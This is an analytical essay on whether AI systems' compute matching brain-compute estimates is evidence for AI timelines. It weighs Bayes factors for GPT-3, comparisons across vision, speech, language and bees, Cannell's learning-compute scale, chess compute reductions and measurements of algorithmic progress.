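AI developers are in a similar position, because they can't build a system that needs more compute than they can afford. Even if a system needs far less, they may have to wait for the right methods and data, and by then they will probably use much more compute than necessary. Either way, the first human-like system will use an amount of compute that developers could afford once the methods and data existed.

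If that range spans six orders of magnitude, the accident view's density is 1/6, or about 0.17. The Bayes factor then falls to 0.16 ÷ 0.17, or about 1, so the match is no longer evidence for either view.

Strictly, we should make the same correction to the dependence view. If the affordable range runs from five orders of magnitude below the brain to one above, it contains about 90% of the bell curve, so the density rises from 0.16 to 0.18. The factor becomes 1.07, which makes no practical difference.

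The factor grows with the width of the range and is roughly 0.16 times the number of orders of magnitude the range contains. Six orders is about a decade's growth in training compute at the pace of the 2010s. Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and chips became cheaper over the same period.

Someone who starts counting earlier gets a wider range. Davidson's own calculation begins with the compute that one dollar would buy in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have started. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. The lower price and higher spending together multiply the compute by almost 18 orders of magnitude, which would bring the factor back to nearly 3.

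### Do the failures of earlier decades count?

Supporters of the dependence view can reply that the correction discards good evidence. People tried for decades to build intelligent programs on machines far weaker than a brain, and failed. If human-like ability could have needed any amount of compute, some of those machines might well have been enough.

We can see how much this matters by dividing the accident view's 20 orders into three parts. Suppose 10 orders lie below the affordable range, 6 inside it and 4 above. The factor of 3 is then the product of three smaller ones:

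| What happened | Chance on the accident view | Chance on the dependence view | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far smaller systems failed | 50% | about 100% | 2 |
| The requirement was then within reach, not still too high | 60% | about 100% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fell where it did within the range | 0.17 per order | 0.16 per order | 1 |

The correction for affordability keeps only the last row. The supporter wants to restore the first.

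The counter-reply is that the smaller systems also lacked methods and data. A researcher in 1975 had no internet text to train on and no transformer, so a human-like program that needed very little compute could have been possible without anyone finding it. Suppose that, if their machines could run such a program, researchers had only a 30% chance of finding it. The accident view gives a 50% chance that the requirement was low enough, so they had a 15% chance of succeeding and an 85% chance of failing. The factor for their failure then drops from 2 to about 1.2.

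Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI depends on when failures start to count as evidence. He treats each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used on an AI system as another chance to produce AGI, and lowers his estimate after each failure. When he uses researchers' working time instead of compute, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises his high-end probability of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25%. He takes both dates somewhat seriously, which seems right, because programmers in the 1960s weren't really attempting to build a large language model, but their failures still provide some evidence.

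The middle row of the table raises an old philosophical problem. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined catching fish with a net that lets small ones through. A catch of large fish is no evidence that the sea contains only large fish, because the net couldn't have caught any others. Similarly, nobody would have asked why GPT-3 matches the brain if AI had not yet become human-like.

But people in 2020 would still have been there to notice if AI hadn't worked. They could have found that it required more compute than they had, so learning that the requirement was within reach gave them information. By contrast, observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was, because otherwise they would not exist.

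Philosophers disagree about how to allow for selection effects. In *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, Kotzen rejects one common method and concludes that selection does not defeat even the fine-tuning argument, which starts from the fact that the laws of physics seem unusually suited to life. So we shouldn't assume that every selection effect reduces the factor to 1.

If we keep the middle row and the reduced figure for past failures, the combined factor is 1.2 × 1.7 × 1, or about 2. Only part of that support is specific to the comparison with brains, because the 1.7 also applies to any other reason for expecting large networks to succeed by 2020.

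### An uncertain brain estimate

The brain's compute could be anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so GPT-3's distance from it is uncertain too. If we treat that range as two standard deviations either side of 10^15, the standard deviation of the dependence view's bell curve grows from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1.8. The curve's density at GPT-3 barely changes, so the factor is still about 3. Doubling the uncertainty about the brain lowers the factor only to 2.7. A wider curve is lower in the middle but higher further out, and GPT-3 is at a distance where the two effects nearly cancel.

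The uncertainty has a much larger effect on people who pick one brain estimate and treat it as known. The next table shows the factor for four distances between model and brain, with everything else unchanged.

| Orders below the brain | How one might get this distance | Factor, accident view over 20 orders | Factor, accident view over 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Brain at 10^13, or GPT-3's training against lifetime compute | 5 | 1.5 |
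| 2.5 | The illustration | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | GPT-3 at 2 FLOP per parameter and one token a second | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | Brain at 10^17, or GPT-2 as the first human-like model | 0.35 | 0.1 |

The third row uses the standard count of GPT-3's compute instead of Christiano's. That correction alone lowers the factor from about 3 to just over 1. With the 10^17 brain estimate, the same observation becomes evidence against the dependence view, by about 3 to 1 or 10 to 1.

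Some informed estimates fall outside the table. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which would place GPT-3 about eight orders of magnitude below it. They also give an 80% chance that AGI will need compute within four orders of the brain's in either direction. That averages 10% per order over eight orders, only twice the accident view's 5%. The 80% estimate is for AI that can do nearly all valuable work, so it doesn't apply directly to GPT-3, but it suggests that a standard deviation of 1.5 orders may be too small.

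### Several matches to choose from

The Great Pyramid of Giza stands at a latitude of 29.9792 degrees north, and light travels at 299,792 kilometres per second. This six-digit match is less remarkable than it looks, because somebody could have tried many monuments, physical constants and units of measurement to find one.

People can also compare AI with the brain in many ways. They can compare compute per second, per task or over a lifetime, or parameters with synapses, and they can count the whole brain or only the language areas. Davidson uses three biological quantities, at 10^21, 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. In *why is neuron count of human brain relevant to ai timelines*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argues that only the compute used by all of evolution matters. Another replies that evolution contributed less than 100 megabytes of information to the mind, while a person learns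 one or a few gigabytes in a lifetime. Someone looking for a match could find an argument for using either evolution or a lifetime.

To estimate the effect, suppose that anything within three orders of the brain, in either direction, counts as a match. That is six orders of the accident view's 20, so a single comparison has a 30% chance of producing a match by accident. On the dependence view, the chance is about 90%, so the factor is 3. Now suppose that someone makes several independent comparisons and reports a match if any one succeeds:

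| Comparisons tried | Chance of a match, accident view | Chance of a match, dependence view | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 66% | nearly 100% | 1.5 |

The real comparisons use the same model and the same brain, so they aren't independent, and trying three of them weakens the evidence from a match less than the last row suggests. Anyone who reports a match should also report the comparisons that failed.

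### "Human-like" judged after the fact

The calculation also assumes that GPT-3 was the first human-like system. If the much smaller GPT-2 was the first, the distance grows to about 4.5 orders of magnitude and the factor falls to 0.35. If the first was a later, more capable model that uses ten times as much compute per token as GPT-3, the distance shrinks to 1.5 orders and the factor rises to 5. Nobody set a test in advance for deciding which model counts as human-like.

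Such judgements are difficult even for careful people. Astral Codex Ten describes how Cotra compared a honeybee with a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The two used about the same amount of compute, and she found them about equally impressive. The reviewer had no idea what that meant, since bees and the program do such different things. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median expert date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

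The dependence view's prediction is loose in the same way. It is unclear why the first human-like ability should appear one order of magnitude below the brain's compute, when published forecasts of full human-level AI tend to start above it. Cotra's report added one order to the brain's compute. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could affect the economy, adds one to two orders for the hardest tasks and allows for another two orders of uncertainty either way. If the bell curve is centred one order above the brain instead of one below, the factor for GPT-3 is 0.35. A supporter can reasonably say that GPT-3 should need less compute because it had only some human abilities. But the supporter has to judge how much less, and everyone making that judgement now knows how large GPT-3 was.

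*Understanding Bayes*, a guide to these methods, calls the extreme version of this an "oracle prior", the prediction you would choose if you could see the result first. It gives the largest possible Bayes factor. With GPT-3 and the accident view unchanged, moving the centre of the curve to exactly 2.5 orders below the brain raises the factor from 3 to 5. Also cutting the standard deviation to half an order raises it to 16.

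### Why a prediction made in advance counts for more

A forecaster who makes a prediction in advance must choose the brain estimate, the measure, the definition of "human-like" and the range without knowing which choices will produce a match. Suppose someone had predicted in 2017, with 80% confidence, that the first program to pass a named test would run at one to four orders of magnitude below a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Under the accident view, with probability spread evenly over 20 orders of magnitude, that range has a 15% chance. If the prediction came true, the odds favoring the forecaster's view over the accident view would rise by a factor of a little over 5, and we would not need to reduce that factor to account for choices made after seeing the result.

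However, writing the prediction down does not remove the effect of affordability. If the affordable range spans six orders of magnitude and includes the predicted three, the prediction has a 50% chance on the accident view, and the factor is only 1.6. A forecaster could have made a similar prediction by extrapolating budgets and chip prices. A harder test would also specify an amount of compute at which the ability should not yet appear, even with good methods and plenty of data.

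Christiano remembers giving the pattern a 50% chance in 2017, but that estimate does not meet these conditions because we don't know what he would have counted as a failure. The older estimates by Moravec and others are better in this respect. According to *Scaling Hypothesis*, they implied decades ahead that compute for the first sub-human systems would become affordable in the 2020s, though we can't judge a forecasting method from its successes alone.

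### Three tests

With the numbers used here, the match supports the dependence view by a factor of perhaps 1 to 3, and by less with the standard count of GPT-3's compute. It also doesn't help us choose among the necessity, method-bound and arrival claims. All three are consistent with a model somewhat below brain scale showing the first human-like abilities, so GPT-3 fits each about equally well.

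A participant in the LessWrong discussion of neuron counts observed that for decades the brain was the only intelligent system people could use to estimate what AI would need. Researchers can now get better evidence by measuring how the abilities of AI systems change with the resources they use. The table lists three tests and what each view predicts.

| Test | Dependence view | Accident view | What the test can refute |
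|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ratio of the model's compute to that of the matching part of the brain similar across abilities? | Similar, within one or two orders | Scattered, and closer to what developers could afford at the time | The method-bound and necessity claims for an ability, if networks match people on less than 0.1% of the relevant compute; the arrival claim, if abilities first appear at unrelated ratios |
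| Does the compute needed for a fixed ability stop falling? | On the necessity claim, it stops near brain scale; on the arrival claim, it can keep falling | It keeps falling, with no special change near brain scale | The necessity claim; also the method-bound claim, if ordinary networks fall below 0.1% |
| Does human-level ability follow once models pass brain scale? | Yes, within a few years | No particular connection; it could come much earlier or later | The arrival claim |

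A result that refutes the method-bound claim also refutes the necessity claim, but an entirely new kind of program could refute the necessity claim alone.

A fall in the compute needed for an ability doesn't count against the arrival claim, which concerns only the first system with that ability. It counts against the necessity claim only if the requirement drops below the brain's compute. A drop from a hundred times the brain's compute to ten times doesn't test that claim.

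The implications of the third test depend on how it fails. If models pass brain scale and human-level ability doesn't follow for decades, the arrival claim is wrong, but the other two could still be right, because brain-scale compute could be necessary without being enough. If human-level ability arrives on far less than brain-scale compute, all three claims are in doubt. Anyone running this test also has to specify whether "passing brain scale" refers to training or use, since Grok 4's training passed the central estimate of the brain's lifetime compute long ago.

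Unlike GPT-3's match, a comparison of ratios across abilities doesn't depend on getting the estimate for the whole brain right. If that estimate is a hundred times too high, every ratio is wrong by the same factor, and similar ratios will still look similar. Suppose we compare three abilities, and the dependence view gives their ratios about a 90% chance of falling within two orders of magnitude of one another. If on the accident view each ratio could fall anywhere in a span of six orders of magnitude, the chance is about 26%. Agreement would then multiply the odds in favor of the dependence view by about 3.5, even after allowing for what developers could afford. How much of the brain to count for each ability is uncertain, and whoever runs the test should decide that before looking at the models.

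## Comparing vision, speech and language separately

Networks that process images or sound can be far smaller than networks that write. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, puzzled over this in *Surprising parameter efficiency vision models* (2023). Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, had 890 million parameters, and Whisper, OpenAI's program for transcribing speech, had about 1.6 billion. In *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), Millidge had put the visual cortex at 100 billion parameters or more. He expected the auditory cortex to be slightly smaller. By these estimates, both programs were about a hundredth of the size of the matching part of the brain, yet he thought Stable Diffusion could already picture things better than almost anyone.

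Language models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, by contrast, were clearly worse than people at producing text. Millidge thought GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about as large as the brain's language areas, but it had still not entirely overtaken people.

His figure for the visual cortex is low if one parameter stands for one synapse. V1, the first area of the visual cortex to receive signals from the eyes, has about 280 million neurons. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, V1 alone has about 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 synapses. But the puzzle remains if we count the language areas the same way. Stable Diffusion has about 3 parameters for every neuron in V1 alone, while GPT-3 has about 110 for every neuron in a tenth of the cortex.

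### Millidge's five explanations

Millidge's favourite explanation was that the comparison is unfair. The visual cortex combines the views from two eyes, allows for the eyes' constant small jumps and follows moving objects, and Stable Diffusion does none of this. He guessed that handling video would take models one or two orders of magnitude larger, and he was about right. Alibaba's video model Wan2.2 (2025) has 27 billion parameters and uses 14 billion at a time, and Lightricks's LTX-2 (2026), which makes video with sound, has 19 billion. But models that make only still images have grown just as much. Alibaba's Qwen-Image (2025) has 20 billion parameters and Black Forest Labs's FLUX.2 (2025) has 32 billion. Speech recognition models have stayed small. Nvidia's Parakeet (2025) has 600 million parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR (2026) has about as many as Whisper.

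His next explanation was that image models can reuse their parameters. A network can learn once how to detect a vertical edge, then apply the same parameters at every point in the picture. Neurons can't move, so the brain needs a separate set of synapses for each part of the visual field. Millidge doubted that this was the full explanation, because newer image models rely less on convolution, the classic way of sharing parameters across a picture, and more on attention.

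A reader replied that attention-based models share parameters too, since they cut the picture into patches and run every patch through the same layers. A brain can't process the patches one after another, because its neurons are slow and it has to make sense of the whole scene in a fraction of a second. This seems right, and it may also explain why language is different. Words reach a person one at a time, so the brain can use the same synapses for each word, just as GPT-3 uses the same parameters for each token.

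Stable Diffusion also reuses its parameters over time. It starts from random noise and runs the same network dozens of times, removing a little of the noise on each run. Millidge suggested that a network that had to produce the picture in one run might need ten times as many parameters. This can't explain Whisper, though, because Whisper doesn't work by repeatedly removing noise.

The other two explanations concern language. The first is that small language models already match people, but their ability is spread so thinly over everything on the internet that they seem stupid on any one subject. Millidge found this hard to believe after using them. People do reportedly lose to small models at guessing the next word in a text, but hardly anyone practises that. The second is that language models are wasteful and could shrink by one or two orders of magnitude. Millidge thought two orders unlikely.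 Qwen3.5, which uses a tenth as many parameters per token as GPT-3, suggests that a reduction of at least one order was possible.

### The same comparison in FLOP

A parameter that a model uses a thousand times counts once towards the model's size but a thousand times towards its FLOP. If reuse explains why image models are so small, the gap should shrink when we compare FLOP instead of parameters.

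This calculation assumes that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, with a tenth of that in the visual cortex, a tenth in the language areas and a twentieth in the auditory cortex. These shares are rough guesses. One run of Stable Diffusion's network takes a little under 10^12 FLOP, and a typical picture needs 50 steps with two runs each, or about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. If a person takes one second to picture something, the visual cortex uses 10^14 FLOP. The model therefore uses about 70% as much compute as the visual cortex to produce a picture, whereas counting only one run would give about 1%.

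Whisper needs about 10^11 FLOP for each second of speech, or 0.2% of what the auditory cortex uses in that time. At one token a second, GPT-3 uses 0.35% of the language areas' compute, so the gaps for speech and language are both large and about the same size. For pictures the gap is reversed, with Stable Diffusion using more compute than the brain, but it is still much closer to the brain than GPT-3 is.

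Image-recognition networks vary widely in how much compute they use. Carlsmith gives about 10^10 FLOP per picture for ResNet-152, which belongs to the family of networks that overtook a trained person on a standard image-classification test in 2015. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* uses a later network, CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per picture. The table uses a tenth of a second of brain time per picture.

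| Task | Model | Model's FLOP | FLOP of the brain area | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a picture | ResNet-152 (2015) | 10^10 | 10^13 | 0.1% |
| Classify a picture | CoAtNet-7 (2021) | 2.6 × 10^12 | 10^13 | 26% |
| Picture a scene | Stable Diffusion (2022) | 7 × 10^13 | 10^14 | 70% |
| Picture a scene | Qwen-Image (2025) | about 10^16 | 10^14 | 100 times |
| Picture five seconds of action | Wan2.2 (2025) | about 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 | 1,000 times |
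| Transcribe a second of speech | Whisper (2022) | 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 | 0.2% |
| Transcribe a second of speech | Parakeet (2025) | 1.5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^13 | 0.03% |
| Write one token in a second | GPT-3 (2020) | 3.5 × 10^11 | 10^14 | 0.35% |

The shares range from 0.03% to 1,000 times, a spread of more than six orders of magnitude. The top figure means little, because nobody can imagine five seconds of film in as much detail as Wan2.2 produces. An illustrator might spend two hours on a picture as finished as one from Qwen-Image, and in that time the illustrator's visual cortex would use 70 times as much compute as the model uses to generate one.

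The lower rows have the opposite problem, because the brain area does more than the model. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute* uses CoAtNet-7 to stand in for V1 and gets 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but then acknowledges that the two do different jobs. The network processes a quarter of a million pixels, while the eye has 120 million rods, which are light-sensitive cells, and the visual cortex also has to piece a scene together from quick glances. The speech comparison had the same problem, because programs could not follow one voice in a crowded room as people do.

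In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), Storrs, a vision scientist, also found it hard to say how much of the visual system's work an image-recognition network captures. Carlsmith guessed that classifying images takes between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex. If so, ResNet-152's compute is 0.1% of the whole visual cortex's, but between 1% and 33% of what the cortex uses to classify images.

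### Bees

Bees make this problem a little easier, because scientists can give a bee and a network nearly the same test. Cotra claimed that vision models are about as capable as bees and use a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked the claim on few-shot image classification, the task of sorting pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each.

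For the bees, she used a 2004 experiment in which bees flew through a maze with three chambers. Each bee saw a sample picture at the start and then had to choose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The researchers trained the bees only to find an identical picture. They then tested them with new pictures, where the right choice was a different picture from the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From where the bees seem to have made their choice, each picture had an effective resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

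The network Shor chose scored 73% on a similar test with five categories. She estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% on five. Her estimate of the bee's compute follows Carlsmith's method:

- A billion synapses at 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike need 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
- Working out when a million neurons fire, at 10^4 FLOP/s each, takes another 10^10.
- About a third of the total, or 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, belongs to the mushroom bodies, the part of a bee's brain that does much of its learning.
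- If a bee takes five seconds to choose, that makes 2 × 10^10 FLOP per picture.

She put the network at 2 × 10^7 FLOP, or 0.1% of the bee's compute. However, she got that figure by scaling down from a related network that shrinks each picture before most of its layers. The network she was estimating keeps the picture at full size for longer and has wider layers. Multiplying out those layers gives about 10^9 FLOP, or about 5% of the bee's compute.

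Even a factor of 20 probably makes the network look better than it is, because the network was built for this one task, while a bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and movement. One reader of the study remarked that a bee might recognise the right picture and still fly somewhere else. Flying may also reduce the computation a bee needs, an advantage that a network given a still picture doesn't have. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a digital model of a bee's brain in which the insect's movements produce clearer signals, so that very few cells can recognise a pattern.

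Shor concluded that her result broadly supports using brains to estimate how much compute AI needs, because a gap of three orders of magnitude is comparable to the uncertainty about brain compute. That standard is very lenient. The corrected figure supports her conclusion better than her original figure did.

The bee also gave *GPT-175bee* its unit of model size, which the post calls "whimsical" with good reason. The post reaches a billion synapses by multiplying about 140,000 neurons in the bee's mushroom bodies by 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure for human brains. Shor's source also gives a billion, but for the bee's whole brain, which works out to only 1,000 per neuron. Nobody seems to have measured the synapse count for chinchillas, so the post borrows a figure from rabbits of about the same size. The unit also doesn't measure ability. Stable Diffusion is slightly less than one bee,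 but it makes images, which no bee can do, and it can't find its way home as a bee does.

### Cannell's ranking

Jacob Cannell, who disputed Byrnes's estimate of the brain's compute, has tried to put brains and networks on a single scale. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of a well-designed system depends mainly on how much compute it has used to learn:

learning compute = operations per second × seconds of learning

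A network's learning compute is its training compute. For an animal, he multiplied its number of synapses by 100 operations a second and by the time it takes to mature. A honeybee has 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its learning compute is about 10^17 operations.

He listed 17 systems, which he says he chose "semi-randomly" and before doing any calculations. The table shows 13 of them. The last column replaces his 100 operations a second with one, which is closer to how often synapses receive spikes.

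| System | Cannell's learning compute | At one operation per synapse per second |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | 10^9 |
| DQN, which learned Atari games | 4 × 10^15 | unchanged |
| Honeybee | 10^17 | 10^15 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | unchanged |
| Lizard | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions | 10^21 | unchanged |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10^21 | 10^19 |
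| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^20 |
| VPT, which learned the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 | unchanged |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | unchanged |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Human brain | 10^25 | 10^23 |

Cannell claims that learning compute explains how systems rank in ability far better than any other simple measure he knows of. He thinks it also explains why people are so much cleverer than other animals. He sees no need for a special human design, because he considers the human brain an ordinary primate brain that grew larger and spends longer learning, with language then allowing each person to learn from everyone who came before. His scale would also resolve Millidge's puzzle, since on it CLIP matches a monkey's visual cortex and GPT-3 comes within a factor of about three of the human language areas.

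However, the match for vision depends on comparing CLIP with a monkey. By the same arithmetic, the human visual cortex has a learning compute of about 10^24, a thousand times more than CLIP. Cannell ranked CLIP between the owl monkey's visual cortex and a person's, but he also told a reader that networks already match the human visual cortex at recognising images. If they do, the ratio of AI compute to brain compute is 0.1% for vision and 30% for language.

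Cannell's comparisons of AI systems with whole animals are even harder to check. He first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans, but withdrew the claim after an organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI objected. He still compared VPT with a cat, though the organiser continued to rank it well below one. Another reader thought Gato, a DeepMind program that could do hundreds of different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard, while Cannell put it closer to a raven. Lizards and ravens are more than three orders of magnitude apart on his scale, so a disagreement like this can determine whether AI compute and brain compute appear to match.

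The list also contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. The accident view is also consistent with a raven being cleverer than a worm, and with GPT-3 doing more than an image classifier from 2012. Only the four or five places where the list puts a brain next to a network test the link between the two. When an animal doesn't fit, Cannell has a separate explanation for it. Some pilot whales have about twice as many neurons in the cortex as people do, but he says they mature faster and have less to learn from in the open ocean. That may be true, but a theory is hard to refute when its exceptions can be explained this way.

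The last column shows a more serious weakness. If each synapse counts as one operation per second, GPT-3 has used more learning compute than an entire human brain, and AlexNet has used more than a lizard brain. Cannell agrees that synapses average about one spike a second, but he counts 100 operations per second to include the idle connections he cited in his argument against Byrnes. That choice builds part of the link into any comparison with networks that run on today's chips.

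He also relies on studies in which networks and brain areas respond alike. But EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) reports that as vision models grow, their behaviour keeps becoming more like that of primates, while their match with brain recordings stops improving. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes a model, much smaller than the leading ones, that predicts how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to pictures. A network can therefore resemble the visual cortex while being far smaller, so the resemblance is weak evidence about how much compute seeing requires.

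### What the ratios imply

One can pick three results that fit the dependence view very well. ResNet-152, Whisper and GPT-3 were each among the first networks to look roughly human at their task, and they use 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.35% of the compute of the matching brain areas. These ratios are within a factor of four of one another, and the test set out earlier allows two orders of magnitude.

But using CoAtNet-7 instead of ResNet-152 changes the vision ratio to 26%, and the three ratios then span slightly more than two orders of magnitude. Counting only the small part of the visual cortex that may classify images has a similar effect. So passing this test is much weaker evidence than the factor of 3.5 that passing a fair test would have provided.

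The accident view can also explain the close agreement. Developers usually want a program of this kind to run quickly on one or a few chips. The chips they used between 2015 and 2022 could do roughly 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is near the central estimate for a large area of the brain. Programs designed for the same hardware would tend to use similar amounts of compute, regardless of how much the brain uses.

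The ratios are much further apart for training compute, which matters for the arrival claim. A tenth of the brain's lifetime compute is 10^23 FLOP. ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOP to train, or 0.01% of that. CLIP, which recognises a much wider range of things and makes fewer odd mistakes, took about 1%, and GPT-3 took about 300%. Even without ResNet-152, vision and language are 2.5 orders of magnitude apart.

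Much of that difference comes from data. Millidge calculated that a person who takes in ten images a second for 18 hours a day sees as many in ten years as the two billion used to train Stable Diffusion. Nobody takes in nearly as much text as GPT-3 did. If human-like ability arrived when training compute neared the brain's, vision and language should not have needed such different shares. This counts against a precise version of that claim, but it is consistent with a loose version that allows three orders of magnitude either way.

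Speech is the hardest case for the method-bound claim. Parakeet transcribes clear speech about as well as a person while using 0.03% of the auditory cortex's compute, which is below the lowest threshold for a "sizeable share". Supporters of the claim can answer that the auditory cortex also recognises music, locates sounds and separates overlapping voices, and that the share would be 3% if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s. Both replies are reasonable, and until somebody matches the tasks properly, the speech comparison refutes neither this claim nor the necessity claim.

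### A fairer test

Face recognition would be a better test than any of these. People with damage to a small area on the underside of the brain can lose the ability to recognise faces while the rest of their sight stays largely normal, so we know fairly well what that area does. A network that only compares faces is about as specialised, so we would avoid comparing a narrow program with a brain area that has many functions.

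The researchers would fix the task, such as deciding whether two unfamiliar photographs show the same person, and the score that counts as human-level. They would also have to choose the brain area and estimate its compute before looking at any network. Suppose they estimated that the area accounts for 0.1% of the brain's compute, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and people took two seconds to decide. The area would use 2 × 10^12 FLOP per decision, and the three thresholds for a network would be 2 × 10^11, 2 × 10^10 and 2 × 10^9 FLOP.

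To test the arrival claim, they would then need the first network to reach the human score, along with its training compute. To test the method-bound claim, they would need the smallest network that anyone can get to reach that score. Repeating this for two or three other abilities, with the same brain estimate, would give ratios that nobody had the chance to choose.

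## Checking whether a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper

If the necessity claim is right, the compute needed for a human ability should stop falling somewhere near brain scale. Chess is a good place to start because a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, so programmers have had decades to do the same with less compute.

### Chess

The computer was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. According to *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, a programmer's blog post from about twenty years later, a home computer with eight cores was still roughly ten times slower at examining positions. Yet a program called Pocket Fritz 4 had already played at grandmaster level on a mobile phone in 2009, because programs had become much better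 at choosing which positions to examine.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from 2020, describes an attempt to find the slowest computer on which a modern chess program could play as well as Kasparov. The experimenter had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of its kind, play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Kasparov's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was about 2850. Stockfish fell to that level at 68 million instructions a second, slightly below the 70 million that a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run.

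The post estimates a reduction in compute of two to three orders of magnitude. This estimate compares Stockfish with other home-computer programs, which reached Kasparov's level only in about 2006, not with Deep Blue.

In a follow-up a year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the same experimenter counted the positions Stockfish examined per move:

| Positions per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
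|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 |
| 1,100,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's level corresponds to about 80,000 positions per move. According to the follow-up, this would take a home computer from 1997, three years later than the first post's date, but its measurements suggest that an older machine would be enough. A Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22 seconds per move on which these ratings are based.

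At three minutes a move, Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions, some 450,000 times as many as Stockfish needs. This isn't an exact ratio of compute, because the two programs do different amounts of work on each position, but that difference would have to be enormous to cancel the gap. The ratings are also approximate, since they come mostly from games between programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning one match didn't prove that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. An error of 100 points would change the number of positions Stockfish needs by a factor of about two.

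So the computer that first beat the champion used far more compute than the task required. The required amount is also tiny compared with a brain. Suppose chess occupies only 1% of a player's brain, or 10^13 FLOP/s on the central estimate. If we count one instruction as one FLOP, the 486 uses 0.0007% of that. Even if the whole brain runs at only 10^13 FLOP/s, the 486 uses 0.07% of the 1% devoted to chess, so the necessity claim is false for chess.

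Unlike Stockfish 8, which follows rules that people wrote, Leela Chess Zero tests the method-bound claim because it uses a trained neural network to guide its search. According to an estimate in the 2020 post, it would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, using about twice the compute that Stockfish needs for the same rating. That is still far below 0.1% of our hypothetical chess region's compute on the central estimate, though the Pentium might not have had enough memory to hold the network.

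A supporter of either claim could answer that chess is a poor example of human thought, because it has a small board and exact rules, and brains did not evolve to search through millions of positions. This is a fair reason not to assume that the compute needed for language will fall as much as it did for chess.

The 486 example also leaves out the compute used to develop Stockfish. Its developers test each change by having the program play thousands of fast games on modern computers, so somebody in 1994 could have run the finished program but would have struggled to develop it.

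### Measuring the fall for language models

For language models, researchers usually measure how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed score on some test. If the least compute used to reach that score was 6 × 10^23 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^23 the next, the requirement fell threefold. They call the cause algorithmic progress, although much of the drop comes from better training text.

The simplest method is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and draw a line through their compute over time. With few models, the result can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in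 a year.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted one formula to more than 200 results, from many models released between 2012 and 2023, on how well the models predicted two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold reduction a year. Epoch AI reports that with updated data the interval widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The formula also falsely assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, and one critic calculated that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

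Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests and 179 models into one scale of capability. Their formula is

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, within which the sizes differed but the methods didn't. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

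e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

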